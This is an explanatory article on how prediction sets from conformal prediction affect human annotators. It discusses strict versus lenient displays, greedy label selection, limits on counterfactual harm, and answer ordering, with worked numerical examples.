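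No experiment can verify this assumption directly, so Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested what it implies about average accuracy. People were more accurate on average with smaller sets that contained the true label, except on easy photographs, where set size hardly mattered. The same result could occur even if some people were right with a larger set and wrong with a smaller one, as long as the reverse was true of more people.

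The researchers also deliberately broke the link between set size and success by shuffling right and wrong answers among the different sets for the same photograph. Even when they did this for every photograph, their best search chose a level with accuracy only 3.8% below that of the best level. The search can therefore tolerate violations of the assumption, though the experiment doesn't show how common violations are.

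With the original answers, the search found a better level than the 2022 method did, which suggests that the earlier choice model described inaccurately how people use sets. However, the search needs the true label after each answer, so a labelling project could run it in a trial on items with known labels, but not on new items.

### When annotators have to choose from the set

The same experiment compared strict and lenient displays. The lenient one added an "Other" option, which let participants pick any of the remaining categories, although the researchers encouraged them to choose from the set. If a set was empty, participants could choose any label under either display.

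People were more accurate with the strict display at every coverage level worth considering, even though it forces an error whenever a non-empty set omits the right label. To explain this, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez counted two kinds of answer in the lenient group. Participants seldom found the right label when the set omitted it, and more often gave a wrong answer when the set contained the right one.

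These counts don't fully explain the result, because the wrong answers include labels that people picked from the set, which a strict display doesn't prevent. A strict display can help only when someone would otherwise have left a set that contained the true label. The invented figures below show the difference for 100 images.

| Sets | Display | Right | Wrong, in the set | Wrong, not in the set |
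|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 with the true label | Lenient | 75 | 9 | 6 |
| 90 with the true label | Strict | 79 | 11 | 0 |
| 10 missed sets | Lenient | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 10 missed sets | Strict | 0 | 10 | 0 |

When the set omitted the true label, the lenient group answered correctly from outside it twice. When the set contained the true label, the group answered wrongly 15 times, but only six of those answers came from outside the set. The strict display corrected four of those six errors and lost the two correct outside answers, for a net gain of two. If it had corrected only one of the six, it would have lowered accuracy, even though the 15 errors far outnumbered the two correct outside answers.

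The strict display raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, but it also raised in-set errors from 16 to 21, replacing scattered mistakes with ones that match the model's suggestions. This may be a good tradeoff for a project that only needs more correct labels. It is a worse one for a project that will use the labels to test or recalibrate the same model, because copied errors make the model look better than it is.

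Whether a strict display helps depends heavily on coverage. In the example, it gains four correct answers for every 90 sets that contain the true label and loses two for every ten that don't, so it stops being worthwhile once coverage falls below about 82%. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the top-10 lists for the hard photographs included the true label only 20% of the time. People got 30.1% of those photographs right, but a strict display would have limited them to 20%.

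The conditions in the experiment by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez favoured restriction. The classifier was almost nine percentage points more accurate than people working alone, so participants who overruled it were often wrong. Choosing "Other" also took an extra step, and the instructions discouraged it. The 2024 trial by Cresswell and colleagues listed every class and included a task on which people beat the model. But it had no strict group, so it can't show whether restriction would help under different conditions.

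Straitouri, Wang and colleagues compare strict displays with aircraft systems that prevent pilots from taking certain actions, but they accept that experts may need to switch such a system off in extreme circumstances. A labelling tool could offer a similar exit, such as a button that sends the item to a reviewer, so that annotators who notice that the right label is missing don't have to record a wrong one. They would still need to notice that it was missing, and participants in the lenient group seldom noticed this and then chose the right label.

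### Leaving out labels that annotators confuse

A conformal set always consists of the model's top-ranked labels, so it may include the label that annotators are most likely to mistake for the right one. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati et al., 2024) shows that choosing labels differently can lead to more right answers, even when the model's probabilities are perfectly accurate.

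In their example, the model gives label 1 a probability of 40%, label 2 35% and label 3 25%. When label 1 is true, people working alone choose among the three at random. When label 2 or label 3 is true, they choose the true label 60% of the time and label 1 otherwise. The table shows how often they would be right with different strict sets, assuming they choose among the remaining labels in the same relative proportions.

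| Set | Right when 1 is true | Right when 2 is true | Right when 3 is true | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 1, 2 | 50% | 60% | 0% | 41% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 33% | 60% | 60% | 49% |
| 2, 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

Conformal prediction can produce only the first three sets (or an empty one), because it can't skip the top label. The best set leaves out label 1, even though the model ranks it most likely, because people confuse it with both other labels.

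Finding the best set is difficult when there are many labels. Ten labels allow about a thousand sets, which a computer can check one by one, but a hundred labels allow more than 10³⁰. De Toni and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. They also prove that no efficient method guarantees a set close to the best in every case, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

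They therefore propose a greedy method, which builds a set one label at a time:

1. Rank the labels by the model's probability and take the top k as candidates.
2. Start with an empty set and add whichever candidate gives the highest estimated accuracy. Continue until the set contains all k candidates.
3. Repeat this for every k, and show the set with the highest estimate found along the way.

The method estimates accuracy by multiplying each listed label's probability by the chance that annotators would pick that label from the set if it were true, then adding up the results. Every run ends with the complete list of the top k labels, and a conformal set is always such a list, so the greedy set can't have a lower estimate than a conformal set based on the same ranking.

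Suppose a model gives forest 50%, willow tree 30% and lizard 20%, and annotators can't tell forests from willow trees but always recognise a lizard. If shown all three labels, they get half of the forests, half of the willow trees and all of the lizards right, for an expected accuracy of 60%. The greedy method starts with forest and adds lizard, which gives an expected accuracy of 70%. Adding willow tree would lower this to 60%, so the method shows only forest and lizard.

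The method doesn't always find the best set. In De Toni and colleagues' three-label example, it starts with label 1 because that label has the highest estimate on its own. It never removes a label, so it can't reach the set {2, 3}. The best set it finds contains all three labels and gives 49%, the same as the best conformal set.

In the researchers' tests, the greedy method nevertheless did as well as checking every set. The table compares the greedy method with the best of four conformal methods. The artificial tasks have ten labels and a classifier that is right 70% of the time. The photographs come from the collection used in Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's experiment.

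| Task | Annotator alone | Best conformal sets | Greedy sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, most accurate annotator | 69.3% | 80.4% | 82.4% |
| Artificial, least accurate annotator | 38.2% | 73.4% | 78.2% |
| Photographs, least distorted | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Photographs, most distorted | 60.3% | 86.0% | 87.4% |

All of these results come from simulated annotators. For the photographs, the simulation was based on how real people working alone had confused the labels, but no real person chose from a greedy set. The simulated annotators also followed exactly the choice model that the greedy method uses to estimate accuracy, which real people may not. However, each conformal method ran at the coverage level that turned out best for it, which made the comparison harder for the greedy method.

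Greedy sets were larger overall in the artificial tasks, but in the case the researchers examined most closely, they were two to three times less likely to contain both the true label and the label most often confused with it. Avoiding such pairs is a direct attempt to reduce one kind of in-set error. Under a strict display, annotators can't choose "willow tree" by mistake if it isn't listed beside "forest".

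But when willow tree is the true label, the same omission guarantees an in-set error. In the forest example, total errors fall from 40% to 30%, but annotators would record every willow tree as a forest, and these mistakes make up all the remaining errors. The labels would contain 80% forests, 20% lizards and no willow trees. A project that used greedy sets to build training data could lose a class this way while its average accuracy improved, so it would need to check accuracy for each class.

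### Limiting harm to people who would have been right

Both the best coverage level and the greedy set maximise average accuracy, so they may lead annotators to get some items wrong that they would have got right alone, while correcting more errors than they cause. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, by Straitouri and colleagues, presents a method that guarantees this harm occurs less often than a limit the project chooses.

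The guarantee comes from conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction that limits an average loss chosen by the designer, here harm, instead of the share of sets that miss the true label. The project needs a held-out batch with true labels and unaided answers. Under counterfactual monotonicity, it can use these answers to count the harm at each cut-off without showing anyone a set. With 999 held-out items and a limit of 3%, it can use any cut-off with at most 29 harmed items, because the calculation adds one harmed case to allow for the new item, which gives 30/1,000.

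A cautious project could instead rely on the weaker assumption about averages, but it would then need longer sets to keep the upper end of the possible range of harm below its limit.

Straitouri and colleagues tested the method with people's answers from two studies and found a trade-off between accuracy and harm. For example, accuracy in the table at the start of this section is highest at 90% coverage. Suppose that the sets omit a correct label the annotator would have chosen alone on 5% of items at 90% coverage, but on only 2% at 95%. A project that limits this harm to 3% of items would have to choose 95% coverage, and accuracy would fall from 86.4% to 85.5%. The loss of accuracy grows as the limit becomes stricter, because nearly every set must then contain every label that someone might correctly choose alone.

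A harm limit restricts in-set errors only where annotators would have been right without the set. With a strict display of the three missed sets from the 2022 deferral study, every answer would have been an in-set error, but only about 28% would have counted as harm, because that is the share people got right without a set. The limit is also an average, so a project could meet it while most of the harm fell on one class or on its most skilled annotators.

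All of these methods treat every wrong label as equally bad. When some mistakes are much worse than others, a person may have good reason to consider labels outside the set. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* gives a rule that accounts for this. The rule starts with each action's largest loss if the true label is in the set. If the largest loss outside the set is higher, it adds the difference multiplied by the miss rate. The person then chooses the action with the lowest total.

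Suppose a set lists eczema and psoriasis, the miss rate is 5%, and the worst possibility outside the set is melanoma.

| Action | Worst cost inside the set | Worst cost outside the set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe a cream | 10 | 200 | 10 + 0.05 × 190 = 19.5 |
| Take a biopsy | 15 | 40 | 15 + 0.05 × 25 = 16.25 |

A doctor who considered only the listed diagnoses would prescribe the cream, but the rule favours the biopsy. A strict display that accepted only "eczema" or "psoriasis" would leave no way to record this doubt. The rule calculates what people should do, so it can't predict whether doctors who see a set would remember to consider melanoma.

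### Showing the set after a first answer

A project can also change when annotators see the model's output. *WhoSaidIt*, a 2026 project, hid the output until annotators had given a first answer. A senior expert then reviewed some of the cases where the annotator and the model disagreed. If a case remained ambiguous, the annotator's original label stood unless there was clear evidence for changing it. This rule prevents doubtful suggestions from replacing correct first answers, but it also preserves some wrong answers.

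The project had no comparison group that saw the model's output from the start, so it can't show how much answering first reduced anchoring. Answering first doesn't remove the model's influence, since some students in the knee X-ray study by Baltay and colleagues abandoned correct first answers after they saw the prediction. It may still weaken that influence, especially for people who would otherwise consider only the listed labels.

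First answers can also make the problem worse if a project uses them to choose annotators. Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, propose a system in which several annotators label each item from a strict set. It selects the annotators for each item partly by their first answers, and excludes anyone whose first answer is outside the set. This removes only people who were wrong if the set contains the true label, but if it doesn't, the system removes everyone who was right, and the remaining annotators may agree on a wrong label. The method performed well in simulations that used real people's unaided answers, but one of the theoretical results Paat and Shen use to justify it assumes that the set always contains the true label.

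To test the effect of order directly, researchers could randomly assign annotators to see a lenient set either immediately or after giving a first answer. Both groups would need the same total time with each item, because Rastogi and colleagues found that people with more time rejected more wrong predictions. Researchers could then compare how often each group chose a wrong label from a set that omitted the correct one, and check whether people who answered first also ignored more sets that would have corrected them.

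Researchers have also done little to test the other design changes against in-set errors. Babbar and colleagues reported in-set error rates for shorter sets in 2022, but the greedy sets have been tested only with simulated annotators, and the harm limit counts spoiled right answers instead. The published counts from the comparison of strict and lenient displays don't separate wrong answers inside the set from those outside it, but researchers could separate them because Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez have released all 194,407 answers. The participants saw sets of every length, including sets of all 16 labels, which ruled nothing out. Researchers could therefore use the answers to those full sets as an unaided control and calculate excess in-set error for each shorter set.
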